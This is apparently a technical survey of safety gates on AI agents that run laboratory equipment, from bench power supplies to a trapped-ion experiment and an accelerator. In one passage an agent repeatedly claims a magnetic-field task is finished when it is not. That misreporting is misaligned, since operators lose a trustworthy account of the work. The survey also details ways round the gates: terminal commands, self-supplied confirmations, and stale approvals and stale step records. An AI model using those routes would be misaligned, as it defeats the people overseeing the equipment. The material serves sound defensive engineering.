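A server for B&K Precision power supplies has the user set the limit instead. According to Glama's *devpsu*, an entry in a directory of MCP servers, the server prompts the user for a maximum voltage and current the first time in a session that the agent tries to change the supply. Any later request above those values needs explicit approval. If the harness cannot display prompts, the server refuses over-limit requests, although its documentation does not explain which limit applies if nobody has entered one.

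The devpsu server checks the existing settings when the agent asks to switch the output on. An "on" command contains no voltage, so if a colleague had left the supply set to 24 volts with the output off, a gate that checked only the numbers in each call would let the agent apply 24 volts to the board.

An operator can also set a hard ceiling in devpsu's launch settings, which approval during the session cannot override. With the 5.5-volt ceiling from the project's example, a user who approves 12 volts by mistake does no damage. The supply also has its own overvoltage and overcurrent protection, but this may not be independent of the agent, because the documentation lists a tool for setting it among those the agent can call. Glama's inspection of version 0.3.0 did not find that tool. The package also installs terminal commands, including one that sends raw instructions to the supply. The session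 prompt applies to MCP calls, so an agent with terminal access could avoid it by using these commands.

devpsu never requires permission to switch the output off. That is usually right, but cutting the power while a board is rewriting its firmware can leave the board unusable. The tool's description contains a warning against this, but nothing enforces it because the supply cannot detect what the board is doing.

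Glama's *psu-mcp* describes a stricter design for the Korad KA3005P supply. The agent has no tool for setting a voltage. The operator stores up to five voltages in the supply's memory by hand and lists them in a configuration file, and the agent chooses among them. The server refuses to switch the output on if the supply's present setting doesn't match a listed voltage, for example because somebody has turned the knob.

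Even with this design, the agent could pick the 5-volt slot while a 1.8-volt chip is connected, because the example configuration includes slots for both voltages. The same mistake is possible with Gigaclank's profiles. A list of permitted voltages protects a board only if the operator or the agent knows which board is connected.

### Access levels and a single switch

An oscilloscope mostly measures, so a wrong command is more likely to lose data than to burn anything. Glama's *scpi-mcp* describes a server for a Rigol oscilloscope with three access tiers: `read_only`, `read_config` and `full`. The server enforces the tier and offers no tool for sending raw commands in SCPI, the text language that many instruments accept, because an agent could use such a tool to bypass the tier. The documentation does not specify who can change the tier or which one is the default.

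Tools that interrupt a measurement, such as stopping the acquisition, also require `confirm=True`. The agent can supply this argument itself, as it can with Gigaclank's argument for wider profiles.

In one of the project's published measurements, no tier of the gate could have made the hazardous step safer, because a person carried it out. A user wanted to see what happens when a 24-volt relay coil loses power without a diode to absorb its stored energy. The agent armed the oscilloscope, the user pulled the supply lead by hand, and the coil produced a spike of −436 volts.

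InstrMCP, a server for laboratories that study quantum devices, divides permissions much more coarsely. It runs inside a Jupyter notebook, a document that mixes text with runnable code. InstrMCP's *Quick Start* describes a default "safe" mode in which the agent can read instruments and notebooks but cannot change the notebook or run code. "Unsafe" mode also lets the agent run arbitrary code. The user switches modes by typing a command in the notebook and restarting the server, which an agent in safe mode cannot do.

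Code that fixes the axis labels on a plot needs the same unsafe mode as code that changes the current in a magnet. A researcher who wants help with the plot therefore has to give the agent access to every instrument that the notebook controls.

A consent step makes up for some of this. caidish explains in *InstrMCP* that the user sees the proposed changes before the agent edits a cell, and must also approve code that the agent runs directly. The buttons are "Decline", "Allow" and "Always Allow". The protection depends on the user reading the code and on how soon they click "Always Allow". In the InstrMCP source code, a third mode, "dangerous", bypasses all of these dialogs.

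The project's documentation and code differ on whether a user must approve new tools that an agent creates for itself. According to the README, the user sees a new tool's full source and must approve it. In the published source code, an agent can create tools only in dangerous mode, and it does so without that approval. The README and the code may come from different versions, so a laboratory would need to check which behavior it has installed. According to the README, the capability labels on these tools are only documentation, and the server does not enforce them.

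InstrMCP's server also runs in the same process as the notebook, so code that a user has approved in unsafe mode could in principle alter the server's settings. The project's scanner blocks certain patterns of code, but it is a list of prohibitions, and Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that nobody notices a missing entry in such a list until something gets through.

| Server | Who can widen the limits | Can the agent widen them during a session? | With nothing configured |
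|---|---|---|---|
| rs3005p-mcp | The operator, by editing the profile file | Yes, to any profile in the file | Hardware limits only |
| devpsu | The user, up to a ceiling in the launch settings | Only with the user's approval | The user sets a maximum at the first write; there is no fixed ceiling |
| scpi-mcp | Undocumented | Undocumented | Simulated oscilloscope; default tier undocumented |
| InstrMCP | The user, with a notebook command and a restart | Not from safe mode; approved code might in unsafe mode | Read only |

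The manufacturer Keysight requires an engineer to approve every command sequence before its MCP server sends it. According to Keysight's *Overview* of the server, the engineer describes a measurement in ordinary language, and the server builds the commands from a definition file for that instrument. If several commands could match the request, the engineer chooses. The server then shows a plain-language preview for approval. It also applies protections specific to each class of instrument.

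By default, Keysight's server checks for errors after every command and stops at the first failure. Users can turn this check off and collect the errors at the end, but then later commands would still run after one fails. For example, if an approved sequence sets a current limit of 0.1 amps and then switches on a supply, and the first command fails, the board would receive power under the previous limit. The approval step also causes delays, because a sequence that the agent writes overnight has to wait until someone reads it.

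There is little evidence about how well any of these gates work. Gigaclank and the developer of devpsu test their software against simulated supplies. The psu-mcp project has 129 tests that run without hardware and six that need a real supply. InstrMCP reports 164 passing tests of its interface, which cover mode switching and consent dialogs. The oscilloscope project's measurements show that an agent can operate the instrument, but they do not test the tiers. Keysight's overview contains no test results. None of the projects reports how often its gate stopped a harmful call or blocked a useful one.

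### Fermilab's list of writable devices

An accelerator has far more settings than a bench supply, and many people share it. PACSys is a Python library for ACNET, the control system for Fermilab's particle accelerators (PyPI, *pacsys*). It includes an MCP server with three tools, for reading a device, writing to it and looking up information about it.

According to pacsys' *MCP Server*, the server always allows reads but denies every write unless its configuration contains a list of writable devices. If someone forgets this file, the agent can't change anything, which is the opposite of what happens when someone forgets Gigaclank's. Somebody will notice the mistake the first time they need the agent to change a setting.

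A write has to pass several checks in turn:

1. The harness asks a person for permission. The documentation assumes Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which prompts its user before a tool call.
2. The server checks that the device is on the list.
3. It checks that the value is within the device's permitted range, if the configuration gives one.
4. It checks that the change from the last value is not too large or too fast.
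5. Fermilab's control system applies its own rules. pacsys' *Writing to Devices* explains that writes need authentication, which for the type of connection the MCP server uses means a Kerberos ticket (a temporary proof of identity), and that some devices also need a particular role.

If the configuration lists writable devices and there is no ticket, the server does not start. The later checks can only narrow what the list allows. pacsys' *Supervised Mode*, which documents the rules in detail, notes that a value range alone does not make a device writable.

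The list can contain patterns as well as names. For example, `M:*` matches every device whose name begins with "M:". Patterns are convenient for large groups of devices, but they weaken deny by default. If an engineer later adds a device whose name begins with "M:", the agent can write to it immediately, even though nobody decided that it should.

A device name can also cover more than one setting. In PACSys, a device has a main setting, on and off commands, and alarm limits, including a field that bypasses the device's abort. The list matches device names, so permission to change the main setting appears to extend to the others. Writing a 1 to the bypass field would even fall inside a permitted range of 0 to 100. If so, an agent could both act under a limit and change it, and a careful configuration would need an extra rule to separate the two.

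### A setpoint inside its range that the gate still refuses

The sample configuration for PACSys makes two devices writable:

| Device | Permitted range | Largest step | Fastest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z:ACLTST | 0 to 100 | 5 | No limit |
| Z:CUBE_Z | No limit | 10 | 2 units per second |

Suppose the agent has set Z:ACLTST to 40 and now asks for 50. The device is on the list, and 50 is between 0 and 100. But the step is

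|50 − 40| = 10,

which exceeds 5, so the gate refuses. The agent can reach 50 by writing 44, 48 and 50 in turn. This gives it, or a person watching, two chances to notice that something is going wrong.

Nothing makes the agent use those chances, though. Z:ACLTST has no rate limit, so the agent could send all three writes within a second. For Z:CUBE_Z, which does have a rate limit, the gate divides the size of the change by the time since the last write. It refuses a change of 8 units after 3 seconds (about 2.7 units per second) but allows the same change after 5 seconds (1.6 units per second).

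A rate limit has a gap of its own, because it averages over any pause. After a minute without writes, a limit of 2 units per second would allow a single jump of

2 × 60 = 120 units.

The step limit of 10 prevents that jump. The two limits work much better together than either alone. Neither controls how fast the device moves after it accepts a value, which depends on the hardware.

Z:CUBE_Z has no range, and PACSys's range check passes any device without one, so the agent could move this device any distance in steps of 10 or less. The gate denies unlisted devices by default, but it allows any value for a listed device unless a range is set. The range check also passes values that are not numbers, and the write tool accepts text and lists. A cautious operator would give every listed device a range and rely on the control system to reject malformed values.

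When PACSys refuses a value as out of range, its message gives the value, the device and the permitted range, so the agent can correct its request. The documentation also shows how to write a rule that adjusts the value instead, for example by changing a request for 200 to 100. This lets the experiment continue, but the success message for a write does not include the value, so the agent might record its measurement as taken at 200.

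The gate measures each step from the last value written through it, rather than from the device's actual setting.

The first write to a device always passes the step and rate checks, because the gate has no earlier write to compare it with. If Z:ACLTST is at 5 and the agent's first request is for 95, the gate allows it.

The gate also records a failed write as the last value. Suppose the device is at 40, and the control system rejects writes of 44 and 48 but then accepts 52. The gate calculates each step as 4 units, but the device moves by 12. According to the documentation, failures leave the record out of date.

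The worst case occurs when someone else moves the device between the agent's writes. Suppose the agent writes 40, and an operator at another console then moves the device to 90. The agent reads 90 and requests 88, a harmless change of 2 units, but the gate measures the step from 40, gets 48 and refuses. Told that its step was too large, the agent might then request 44. The gate calculates a step of 4 and allows it, so the device drops by 46 units, the kind of large jump the limit was meant to prevent.

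The gate could avoid most of this by reading the device just before each write and measuring the step from that value. An operator could still change the setting between the read and the write. To rule that out, the agent and the operator need a way to take turns.

PACSys has a published manual and sample configuration, but no published results from agents working on an accelerator. Its audit log records both allowed and denied requests, so a laboratory using PACSys could collect the missing figures.

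### One lock for agents, people and scripts

Du and colleagues' main recommendations for the Advanced Photon Source include taking turns. They regard the agent as a fallible operator, so they want limits placed where they would catch anyone's mistake. Travel ranges, speeds, exposure times and forbidden combinations of states should be set in the firmware or the control system where possible, and otherwise in ordinary tool code. A request outside those limits should fail before it reaches the hardware.

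The gateway they recommend is read-only by default and sits between the agent's computer and the control system, so it also restricts any script the agent writes that opens its own connection. It can log and slow down the agent's traffic without affecting anyone else's.

The gateway can block the agent from moving the wrong motor, but it handles only the agent's traffic, so it can't detect that a scientist is already moving a motor the agent is allowed to move. Du and colleagues therefore propose a shared lock. A program or person must hold the lock to change the instrument, but not to read from it. The system rejects or queues changes from anyone who doesn't hold it.

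A lock that only agents check would not prevent collisions caused by other users' software. Suppose an agent takes the lock and begins moving a sample toward a detector. A visiting scientist then starts an alignment script from last year, which moves the detector toward the sample. The two pieces of equipment collide because the script predates the lock and never checks it, even though the agent has followed every rule and the lock's record shows a single holder.

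Adding the check to that one script would not be enough, because there are always other scripts, notebooks, control screens and handheld controllers. The lock has to be at a point that all their commands pass through, and it has to reject changes from anyone who does not hold it. Du and colleagues want it as close as possible to that point. A guard inside the harness can stop one agent from issuing two conflicting calls, but it has no effect on a second program that doesn't use the harness.

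Some equipment cannot support such a lock. The Korad supply behind psu-mcp has no way to disable its front panel, and it acts on the latest command, whether that came from the panel or the computer. The project relies instead on an instruction to the operator not to touch the panel while the agent is cycling the power.

Du and colleagues add several conditions to the lock. It should record who holds it and what it covers, so that an agent scanning one sample does not prevent a colleague from adjusting unrelated equipment. An operator must be able to revoke it, and an emergency stop must not require it. The lock should also expire safely if its holder crashes. This is harder than it sounds because a motor can keep moving after the program that started it has crashed, so the lock should stay in place until the motor has stopped.

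A lock also doesn't stop its holder from sending bad commands. An agent with sole control of a motor can still drive it into a wall, so the ranges and step limits remain necessary.

The Advanced Photon Source already has parts of this arrangement. Its accelerator software uses channels that mark hardware as under modification, which prevents new automated processes from starting on it. At some beamlines, BAIT MCP provides similar protection by allowing only one scan or write at a time, but this covers only the requests that pass through it. Du and colleagues recommend the lock that covers every path, but do not report one in operation.

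### Agents at work on the beamlines and the accelerator

The evidence from working deployments is mostly descriptive. In one session, a user at an X-ray microscope showed the agent overview images of a patterned device and asked for a fine scan around the center of an interface. The agent fitted a line to the interface, calculated the coordinates of its center and made a single call to the scanning tool. A gate could check that those coordinates were within the stage's travel, but only the scientist could judge whether the agent had picked the right interface.

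On the accelerator side, the laboratory uses Osprey, a platform that several accelerators have adopted. The accelerator's control system has a few million channels, and every beamline depends on the same machine, so an agent has no natural boundary within which it could work without affecting others. Most of the deployment is therefore read-only. For writes, Osprey checks that the channel is on an allowlist and that the value is within that channel's limits, much as PACSys does.

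Much of the useful work needs few writes or none. One agent searched two years of archived data to find which beam-position monitors failed most often, so that staff could repair the worst ones first. Another looked for the source of an unwanted 60-hertz motion in the beam and found a power supply that stood out from the others. Staff have scheduled it for inspection. A strictly read-only gate would have stopped this second task, because the system does not store the fast measurements continuously and the agent had to configure and fire a data-acquisition trigger to obtain them.

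When agents change the accelerator's settings, Du and colleagues confine them to well-defined procedures. In one, the agent measures the quality of the beam in the injector, which supplies the main ring. It chooses the configuration and starts an existing routine, which determines how to vary the magnets. This leaves the agent fewer ways to go wrong than if it wrote each magnet setting itself, although Osprey also allows agents to do that.

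Du and colleagues do not report how many calls their gates have refused, how many of those refusals were mistaken, or whether any agent has damaged equipment. Their strongest practical finding is that they have repeatedly replaced models and harnesses without changing the code that controls the instruments, which suggests that a gate in that code can outlast the models it was built for.

Osprey does not yet arbitrate between two agents trying to change the same part of the accelerator. Du and colleagues write that this has not been a practical problem, because so few writes are possible. They expect to need explicit arbitration as agents gain autonomy and more of them run at once.

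## A trapped-ion experiment: one approval for each operation

The gates on bench supplies and accelerators compare the number in a call with a stored limit. This check doesn't work when an agent writes its own control programs, because a program can calculate thousands of settings that appear nowhere in its text. To address this, Wang and colleagues published a system in June 2026 with a gate that runs each program in a simulator, checks every operation the simulator records, and then approves the program for a single run.

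A trapped-ion experiment uses electric fields to hold individual charged atoms in a vacuum chamber. Lasers cool the atoms, change their internal states and read those states, so researchers can use the atoms as the bits of a quantum computer.

The trap at Duke held one calcium ion and one molecular ion, and the lasers acted on the calcium. A control system called ARTIQ ran the experiment from Python scripts and timed its signals to the nanosecond. The agent wrote these scripts itself, whereas agents in earlier demonstrations on quantum hardware chose among routines that researchers had written.

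### One script's path through the gate

Suppose a researcher asks the agent to find the laser frequency that the calcium ion absorbs. The agent writes a script that steps a signal generator, which tunes the laser, from 199 to 201 MHz and counts photons from the ion at each step. The operator allows this generator to run between 190 and 210 MHz, at up to half of its full amplitude. (These figures are illustrative.)

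1. The agent submits the script as a tool call. It can connect only to the safety filter, a program that stands between the agent and the tool server for ARTIQ.
2. The filter screens the code without running it. It looks for forbidden constructs, such as commands that would reach the host computer's operating system.
3. A simulator on a separate computer runs the script with software models in place of the real devices. It records every hardware operation the script would perform.
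4. The filter compares each recorded operation with the operator's limits for that device. The limits cover frequencies, amplitudes, output voltages and digital pulses.
5. If everything passes, the filter issues an authorization token, a record that approves this call with exactly these contents.
6. The filter uses up the token and forwards the call, and ARTIQ runs the script on the hardware. The results and any error messages go back to the agent, which can revise the script and submit it again.

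The token works only once and only for this call. Two simultaneous requests cannot both use it, and if the agent changes even one character of the script, the new version needs its own review.

The simulated run catches mistakes that are hard to find by reading the code. Suppose a script should set the amplitude to 0.1 on every pass through a loop, but a bug makes it add 0.1 each time, starting from 0. On the sixth pass the amplitude reaches 0.6, above the limit of 0.5. The number 0.6 appears nowhere in the script, but the simulator records it, and the filter blocks the whole script before any of it reaches the hardware. A gate that checked commands one by one during the real run would allow five passes and stop at the sixth, leaving the experiment half finished.

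The simulator began as a tool for testing laboratory software. *Functional Simulation of Real-Time Quantum Control Software* (Riesebos and Brown, 2022) describes how it replaces each device driver with a simplified model that records what the script sets and when. Simulated runs were on average 6.9 times faster than runs on the real controller. Experiments with long delays gained the most, because the simulator can skip the delays. At that average speed, checking an hour-long experiment would take about nine minutes. Scripts that pack many operations into a short time gain much less, and one benchmark ran slower in simulation than on the hardware.

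The filter stores a fingerprint of each script that passes. If the agent submits exactly the same text again, the filter issues a new token without repeating the simulation.

The simplified models do not reproduce some advanced features of the device drivers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that for those features the recorded operations can differ from what the hardware does.

### When a person has to approve

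If the simulator's computer is down, a script that needs a new review has to wait for the operator. Waiting does little harm to the equipment, because the ions can stay in the trap as long as its radio-frequency field is on. But an agent that gets stuck at midnight may lose the rest of the night's measurements.

Turning that field off always requires a person's approval. "Off" is not the safe state in this experiment, because turning the field off releases the ions and somebody then has to reload the trap. The operator also has to approve destructive commands to the ARTIQ controller and any call to an instrument that the simulator does not model.

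The operator issues these tokens separately from the automatic review. A human-issued token can have a quota, such as 20 runs, and stays valid across sessions until the quota runs out or somebody revokes it. The operator then doesn't have to keep approving the same call all night. However, the operator has reviewed the call only once, and the apparatus may have changed by the twentieth run. A large quota comes close to the standing permission in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026), where a key grants a level of access and no operation needs its own token.

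Wang and colleagues give two conflicting accounts of what happens when a script uses a device that the operator has not listed. In their description of the review, the filter blocks the script and refers it to a person, who can add the device with suitable limits or approve that one call. In their table of the filter's boundaries, a channel that the operator has not declared "is out of scope and passes". Only the first behavior is deny by default. The software is openly available, and a laboratory that installs it should check which behavior it has by trying an unlisted channel with nothing connected to it.

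### A new token for the same action

A single-use token doesn't guarantee that an action happens only once. Suppose a script runs but the reply to the agent is lost. After a timeout, the agent submits the same text again. The fingerprint matches, so the filter issues a new token and the script runs a second time. Repeating a frequency scan wastes a few minutes, but a script that lets a measured amount of gas into a chamber would deliver twice the intended dose.

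Agents often retry like this. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, gave agents from three model families high-risk tasks and made the outcome of an action uncertain. The agents proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of 10,152 runs, and in 58% of runs where an acknowledgment went missing. The actions were things like payments and messages, so the rate for laboratory equipment could be quite different.

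Xu and colleagues solve part of the problem by counting uses against the person's original confirmation instead of against each token, so a new token doesn't increase the number of permitted runs. A human-issued token with a quota of one would have a similar effect in the trapped-ion system, because the agent cannot issue itself another.

Counting does not show whether the first attempt worked. If the agent may retry, the device must detect the repeated request and return its earlier result instead of acting again, which a simple valve can't do. Designers can often avoid this problem by choosing commands that are harmless to repeat. For example, sending "move to 5 mm" twice leaves a motor at 5 mm, while sending "move 1 mm further" twice moves it 2 mm.

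### The gas doser and the oven

Wang and colleagues keep two especially hazardous pieces of equipment away from the agent, and they do it in different ways.

The gas doser is an electrically controlled valve that lets oxygen into the vacuum chamber, where it reacts with a trapped calcium ion to begin forming the molecular ion. Even the intended dose greatly disturbs the vacuum. In earlier work at Duke, described in *Adiabatically controlled motional states* (Qi, Reed and Brown, 2022), letting in oxygen through a hand-operated valve raised the pressure from about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 5 × 10⁻⁹ torr, a factor of 250.

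The doser's valve and its high-voltage line appear in the simulator's record, and the operator has marked both as denied. If the agent writes a script that uses either one, the filter rejects the whole script.

The oven heats calcium to supply atoms for the trap. It runs from a bench power supply on a serial cable that isn't connected to ARTIQ, so the oven never appears in the simulator's record and the filter could not check a command to it. Wang and colleagues therefore give the agent no tool for the oven.

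When the filter denies a call, it logs the refusal, so the operator can learn that the agent tried to open the valve and can ask why. But this protection depends on a correct configuration entry and a simulator that records the valve accurately. Withholding the interface depends on neither, because the agent has no call to make.

Giving the agent no interface to the oven protects the oven only while the agent can't reach it another way, such as through a tool server for bench power supplies or a terminal on the computer connected to the oven's power supply. At Duke, the agent can connect only to the filter, and the laboratory has disabled terminal access and forwarding to other machines.

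Denying the agent access to the oven also prevents some useful work. If the trap loses its ions at night, the agent cannot reload it, and the experiment waits for a person.

### What the agent accomplished

Wang and colleagues used an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agent worked across many sessions and kept its goals and progress in text files. A researcher started each of five calibration stages with a short prompt and supplied facts about the apparatus, such as the angles and power of the lasers, when the agent needed them.

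| Stage | What the agent did | Advice from the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Doppler cooling | Chose the laser power and wrote the first cooling sequence | None |
| Spectroscopy | Found the ion's absorption line with a coarse scan and measured it with a fine one | None |
| Sideband cooling | Cooled the ions' shared motion almost to its lowest possible energy | Take more data, fit whole scans and use a stricter test of the fit; shorten the sequence |
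| Rabi flopping | Switched the ion between two states with a pulse of 4.97 microseconds | None |
| Ramsey measurement | Measured how long the ion's quantum state lasted, about 904 microseconds | None |

When the operator asked for a shorter cooling sequence, the agent switched to a different method and cut the time from about 80 to 19 milliseconds. A program that only adjusted the settings of a fixed routine could not have switched methods.

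The agent needed much more help with a harder task, canceling the magnetic field from mains electricity, which oscillates 60 times a second and disturbs the ion. The agent had to measure the disturbance with the ion and drive a coil to cancel it. The correction extended the ion's signal from about 180 microseconds to about 1,480. Synchronizing the measurements with the mains gave almost the same figure, which is good evidence that the coil was canceling the field.

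The agent first adjusted the strength and timing of the correction as a whole. Progress stalled because the coil and its amplifier shifted each frequency in the signal by a different amount. The agent repeatedly said it had finished, and the operator had to direct it toward correcting each frequency separately. The operator also caught errors in the curve fitting that would have made the result look better than it was.

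When Wang and colleagues later asked the model the same technical questions in a new conversation, it answered them correctly. They suspect that the long record of its earlier attempts had kept it on the same approach, although their evidence comes from only one campaign. A permission gate could not have helped, because sending a safe but ineffective signal to a coil breaks no limit.

At Maryland, the agent operated the real control hardware of a separate ytterbium experiment without a signal from any ions. *Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?*, an account from the National Quantum Laboratory (QLab) at Maryland, lists this test among the system's live trapped-ion experiments. The test shows that the software works with a second laboratory's equipment, but the agent did not calibrate an ion there.

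### The 631 approved scripts

Wang and colleagues also used the Maryland installation to test how often the gate refuses legitimate work. They submitted 631 realistic calibration scripts for cooling, spectroscopy, and Rabi and Ramsey measurements, and the gate approved all of them.

If these scripts were a random sample of ordinary work, the result would be strong. When an event does not occur in *n* independent trials, its true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, and here

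3 / 631 ≈ 0.5%.

That is well under the 5% that Bhattarai and Vu proposed as a ceiling for false refusals.

But the scripts came from a test set, and they all belong to the kind of work the gate's designers had in mind. Many are probably similar. Because the gate follows fixed rules, near-copies of a script will usually get the same result, so the test may cover far fewer than 631 distinct situations.

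The set also leaves out legitimate work that the gate is designed to refuse. A physicist may want to measure an ion and reset it only if it is in the wrong state. The code screen rejects scripts that visibly make such a choice, and the physicist would reasonably call that a false refusal. Calls that need a person's token are a separate burden, and Wang and colleagues do not report how many tokens the operator issued or how long the agent waited for them.

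Wang and colleagues credit the perfect score to the gate's fixed rules, but fixed rules can also be consistently wrong. If the operator had typed an upper limit of 20 MHz instead of 210 MHz, the gate would have refused every good scan in the example above.

The score may also change as the gate develops. The code screen currently blocks a list of prohibited constructs, and Wang and colleagues want to replace that list with an allowlist of constructs that the rest of the filter can check. They expect that the allowlist may reject some legitimate scripts that the current screen accepts. Their adversarial testing also found gaps in the gate's protection. They consider that protection adequate against an agent's honest mistakes but not against a determined attacker.

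A long record of daily use would be more informative than a larger test set. *Agent-Based Autonomous Calibration and Control of a Neutral-Atom Quantum Processor* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to providing one. It describes an agent that helped maintain a quantum processor in Beijing for 90 days and logged 877 tasks. The agent mostly ran scripts that the laboratory had already authorized, and ordinary software outside the model enforced limits, such as a maximum of 2 volts for each step of a steering mirror. The log records whether each calibration succeeded, but the paper does not report how often a safety check refused a command, so the rate of false refusals in daily use remains unknown for both systems.

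### Code that depends on a measurement

A simulated run can show only what a script does for one set of measurement results. In the trapped-ion system, the simulated photon counter always returns zero, as if the ion were dark.

Suppose a script contains the rule "if the ion is bright, send a second pulse at amplitude 0.8". In the simulation the ion is never bright, so the simulator records no second pulse and no amplitude above the limit of 0.5. In the real experiment the ion is sometimes bright, and the script then sends the second pulse. The code screen is partly meant to reject such scripts, but it can recognize only the more obvious ones.

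Simulating both outcomes would work for one measurement but soon becomes impractical. If each of *n* measurements can send the script down one of two branches, there are 2ⁿ possible paths. Twenty measurements give 1,048,576 paths, and the agent's calibrations took 100 measurements for a single point on a graph. A script that repeats a step until a measurement gives the desired result may have no fixed number of paths.

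This limitation did not affect the five calibrations, because their scripts specify every hardware operation before reading any result. The agent still reacts to results, but only between scripts, and each new script goes through the gate.

A limit in the signal generator itself would cover the missing branches. It would stop the pulse at 0.8 whatever the ion had done, because it acts on the actual command rather than a prediction of it. Du and colleagues advise putting limits in firmware where possible, and that advice applies here if the extra check does not disturb the experiment's timing.

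### Approvals that outlast a limit

The filter's stored fingerprints never expire. Suppose that on Monday it approves a script that uses an amplitude of 0.45, under the limit of 0.5. On Tuesday somebody installs a more delicate component, and the operator lowers the limit to 0.3. If the agent submits Monday's script again, the filter matches its stored fingerprint and issues a token without checking the amplitude against the new limit, so the script still runs at 0.45.

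To prevent this, the operator has to cancel the stored approvals after tightening a limit. The filter does not detect the change or work out which scripts it affects. Wang and colleagues decided against simulating every stored script again after each change, because operators adjust limits often during routine tuning and the simulations would take too long.

An expiry time would help somewhat. The tokens in *AGENTCAP* (2026) carry an expiry time and a maximum number of calls. Before execution, a gateway checks both limits and whether anyone has revoked the token. If stored approvals lasted one hour, Monday's script would need a new review on Tuesday. But a script approved ten minutes before the change could still run under the old limit for 50 minutes after it.

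A better solution is to store the version of the limits with the fingerprint. When the operator changes a limit, the old approvals no longer match, and the filter simulates a script again only if the agent submits it, which avoids simulating hundreds of old scripts that nobody will use. The fingerprint should also cover any saved values that a script reads. The agent's later calibrations read the laser frequency from a stored result, so the same script can produce different settings on different days.

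### Safe commands in a useless experiment

Because the filter has no model of the physics, a script can cool the ion with a badly aimed laser, measure only noise and still pass every check. Wang and colleagues expect the agent to notice such errors from its results. It often did in their calibrations, but its repeated claims to have finished the magnetic-field task show that it can't always be relied on to do so.

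Some laboratories simulate more of the physical process. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) compares several approaches and describes PRISM, which tests laboratory protocols in a digital twin, a software model of the laboratory, to catch physical and sequencing errors. A digital twin can reject a procedure whose commands are each allowed but make no sense in that order. However, somebody has to build the model and keep it accurate, and an ion's interaction with several lasers is harder to model than a list of voltages.

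Even a good model will not include everything that people do in the laboratory. In an example from Guo and colleagues, one laser's frequency was off by 107 MHz from its expected value and, seven seconds later, by 565 MHz. Somebody was adjusting the laser by hand and nothing had broken, but nobody could have known that from the readings alone. Any experiment using this laser would have given meaningless data, even if every command in its script had been safe.

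### What the operator has to get right

The gate's protection is only as good as the limits the operator writes, and limits on separate devices can miss a dangerous combination. Suppose two channels feed the same laser beam, each can deliver 80 milliwatts, and the optics can withstand 100. If the operator sets each channel's limit at 80, a script can run both at full power and send 160 milliwatts into the optics without breaking either limit. Wang and colleagues leave the operator to write a limit for the total power.

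Limiting the total within one script may still not be enough, because the filter checks only the outputs that script sets. If an earlier script left one channel on at 80 milliwatts, a later script could set the other to 80 as well. Capping each channel at 50 milliwatts prevents this, since the total can then never exceed 100, but the agent can no longer run one channel at 80 when the other is off.

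The operator can check the limits without risking the equipment by disconnecting the hardware and running two short scripts for each device through the simulator and the comparison. One script uses a value just inside the limit, and the other uses a value just outside it. If both pass, the limit is missing or too loose, and if the filter refuses both, the limit is too tight. Rerunning the scripts after every edit to the configuration would catch many typing errors, but not a badly chosen limit that the operator had typed correctly.

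## A sputtering machine: access tiers, interlocks shared with the operator, and errors no gate could catch

The trapped-ion gate reviews every script before it runs. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (September 2026), Oleksiy Penkov of Zhejiang University in China and his colleagues used a coating machine that gives the agent broader permission. The agent holds a key for a level of access and can start any number of programs within that level.

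Penkov has a commercial interest in the results as the founder and owner of APS Technology, which sells the control software that the study evaluates, the machine's emulator and the laboratory's electronic notebook. Another author holds shares in APS Technology, and a third is a director of the firm that built the machine. Partly because of these interests, the team set its criterion for success before running any of the agent's recipes and published a list of 16 defects, several of them in its own products.

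### How the machine coats a mirror

In sputtering, an electrical discharge in low-pressure gas knocks atoms off a block of material, and the atoms settle as a thin film on a nearby object. The machine has several such sources, and a holder carries the object from one to the next. A shutter controls how long each source deposits material on the object.

No single material reflects X-rays well when they strike it head-on. Manufacturers therefore stack many pairs of thin layers, so that the weak reflections from each pair add up. CXRO, the X-ray optics center at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, supplies coatings of this type for chip-making tools, synchrotrons and space telescopes. The thickness of one pair is the period, *d*. Ignoring a small correction for refraction, the mirror reflects a wavelength λ most strongly at an angle θ from its surface when

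λ = 2*d* sin θ.

A mirror whose period is 20% too long therefore reflects a wavelength 20% too long at the intended angle.

The agent had to make a mirror from 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon with a period of 6.85 nanometers. The machine controls each layer's thickness through time alone, so the agent divided the thickness it wanted by the rate in the laboratory's records. Ruthenium makes up 21.5% of the period and carbon the rest:

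- ruthenium: 0.215 × 6.85 / 0.04711 ≈ 31.3 seconds
- carbon: 0.785 × 6.85 / 0.04030 ≈ 133.4 seconds

The agent put these times into a recipe, a program in the machine's own language that also sets the power supplies, gas flows and valves.

### Seventeen tools in three tiers

The agent reached the machine through an MCP server with 17 tools. Each tool corresponds to something the control software could already do. A key opens them in three capability tiers, or named levels of access:

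| Tier | Tools it adds | What they allow |
|---|---|---|
| Read | 12 | Inspecting devices, interlock rules, alarms, the event log and past runs |
| Recipe | 4 | Validating, uploading, starting and aborting recipes |
| Manual | 1 | Sending a command straight to a device, as the operator's panels do |

The tiers are cumulative, so a Manual key opens all 17 tools. Each installation also has two ceilings that lower every key at once. If the laboratory disallows Manual, a Manual key works only as a Recipe key, and if it disallows Recipe as well, every key can only read. With the tiers numbered 1 to 3,

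effective tier = min(tier of the key, ceiling of the installation).

A laboratory that sets its ceiling at Recipe therefore doesn't have to track down old Manual keys. The software applies the ceilings when it starts, so a lowered ceiling probably takes effect only after a restart.

The control software checks every incoming command against the tier of its key and rejects any call above that tier before it reaches the hardware. The MCP server only forwards calls and has no privileges beyond the key it presents, so an agent would gain nothing by tampering with the server's list of tools.

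Penkov's team gave the agent a Recipe key, which still let it switch on a power supply or move the holder by running a recipe. The agent used short test recipes to diagnose problems that a person might have investigated with direct commands. The Recipe tier's main advantage is that every action appears in text that software can check and a person can read.

Cumulative tiers don't allow some sensible combinations of permissions. An agent that watches a run overnight with a Read key cannot abort it, because aborting belongs to the Recipe tier. An agent that only drafts recipes for a person to run still needs a key that can start them, because validating and starting recipes are in the same tier. Seventeen separate switches would allow both arrangements, but someone would have to choose among 2¹⁷ = 131,072 settings instead of three.

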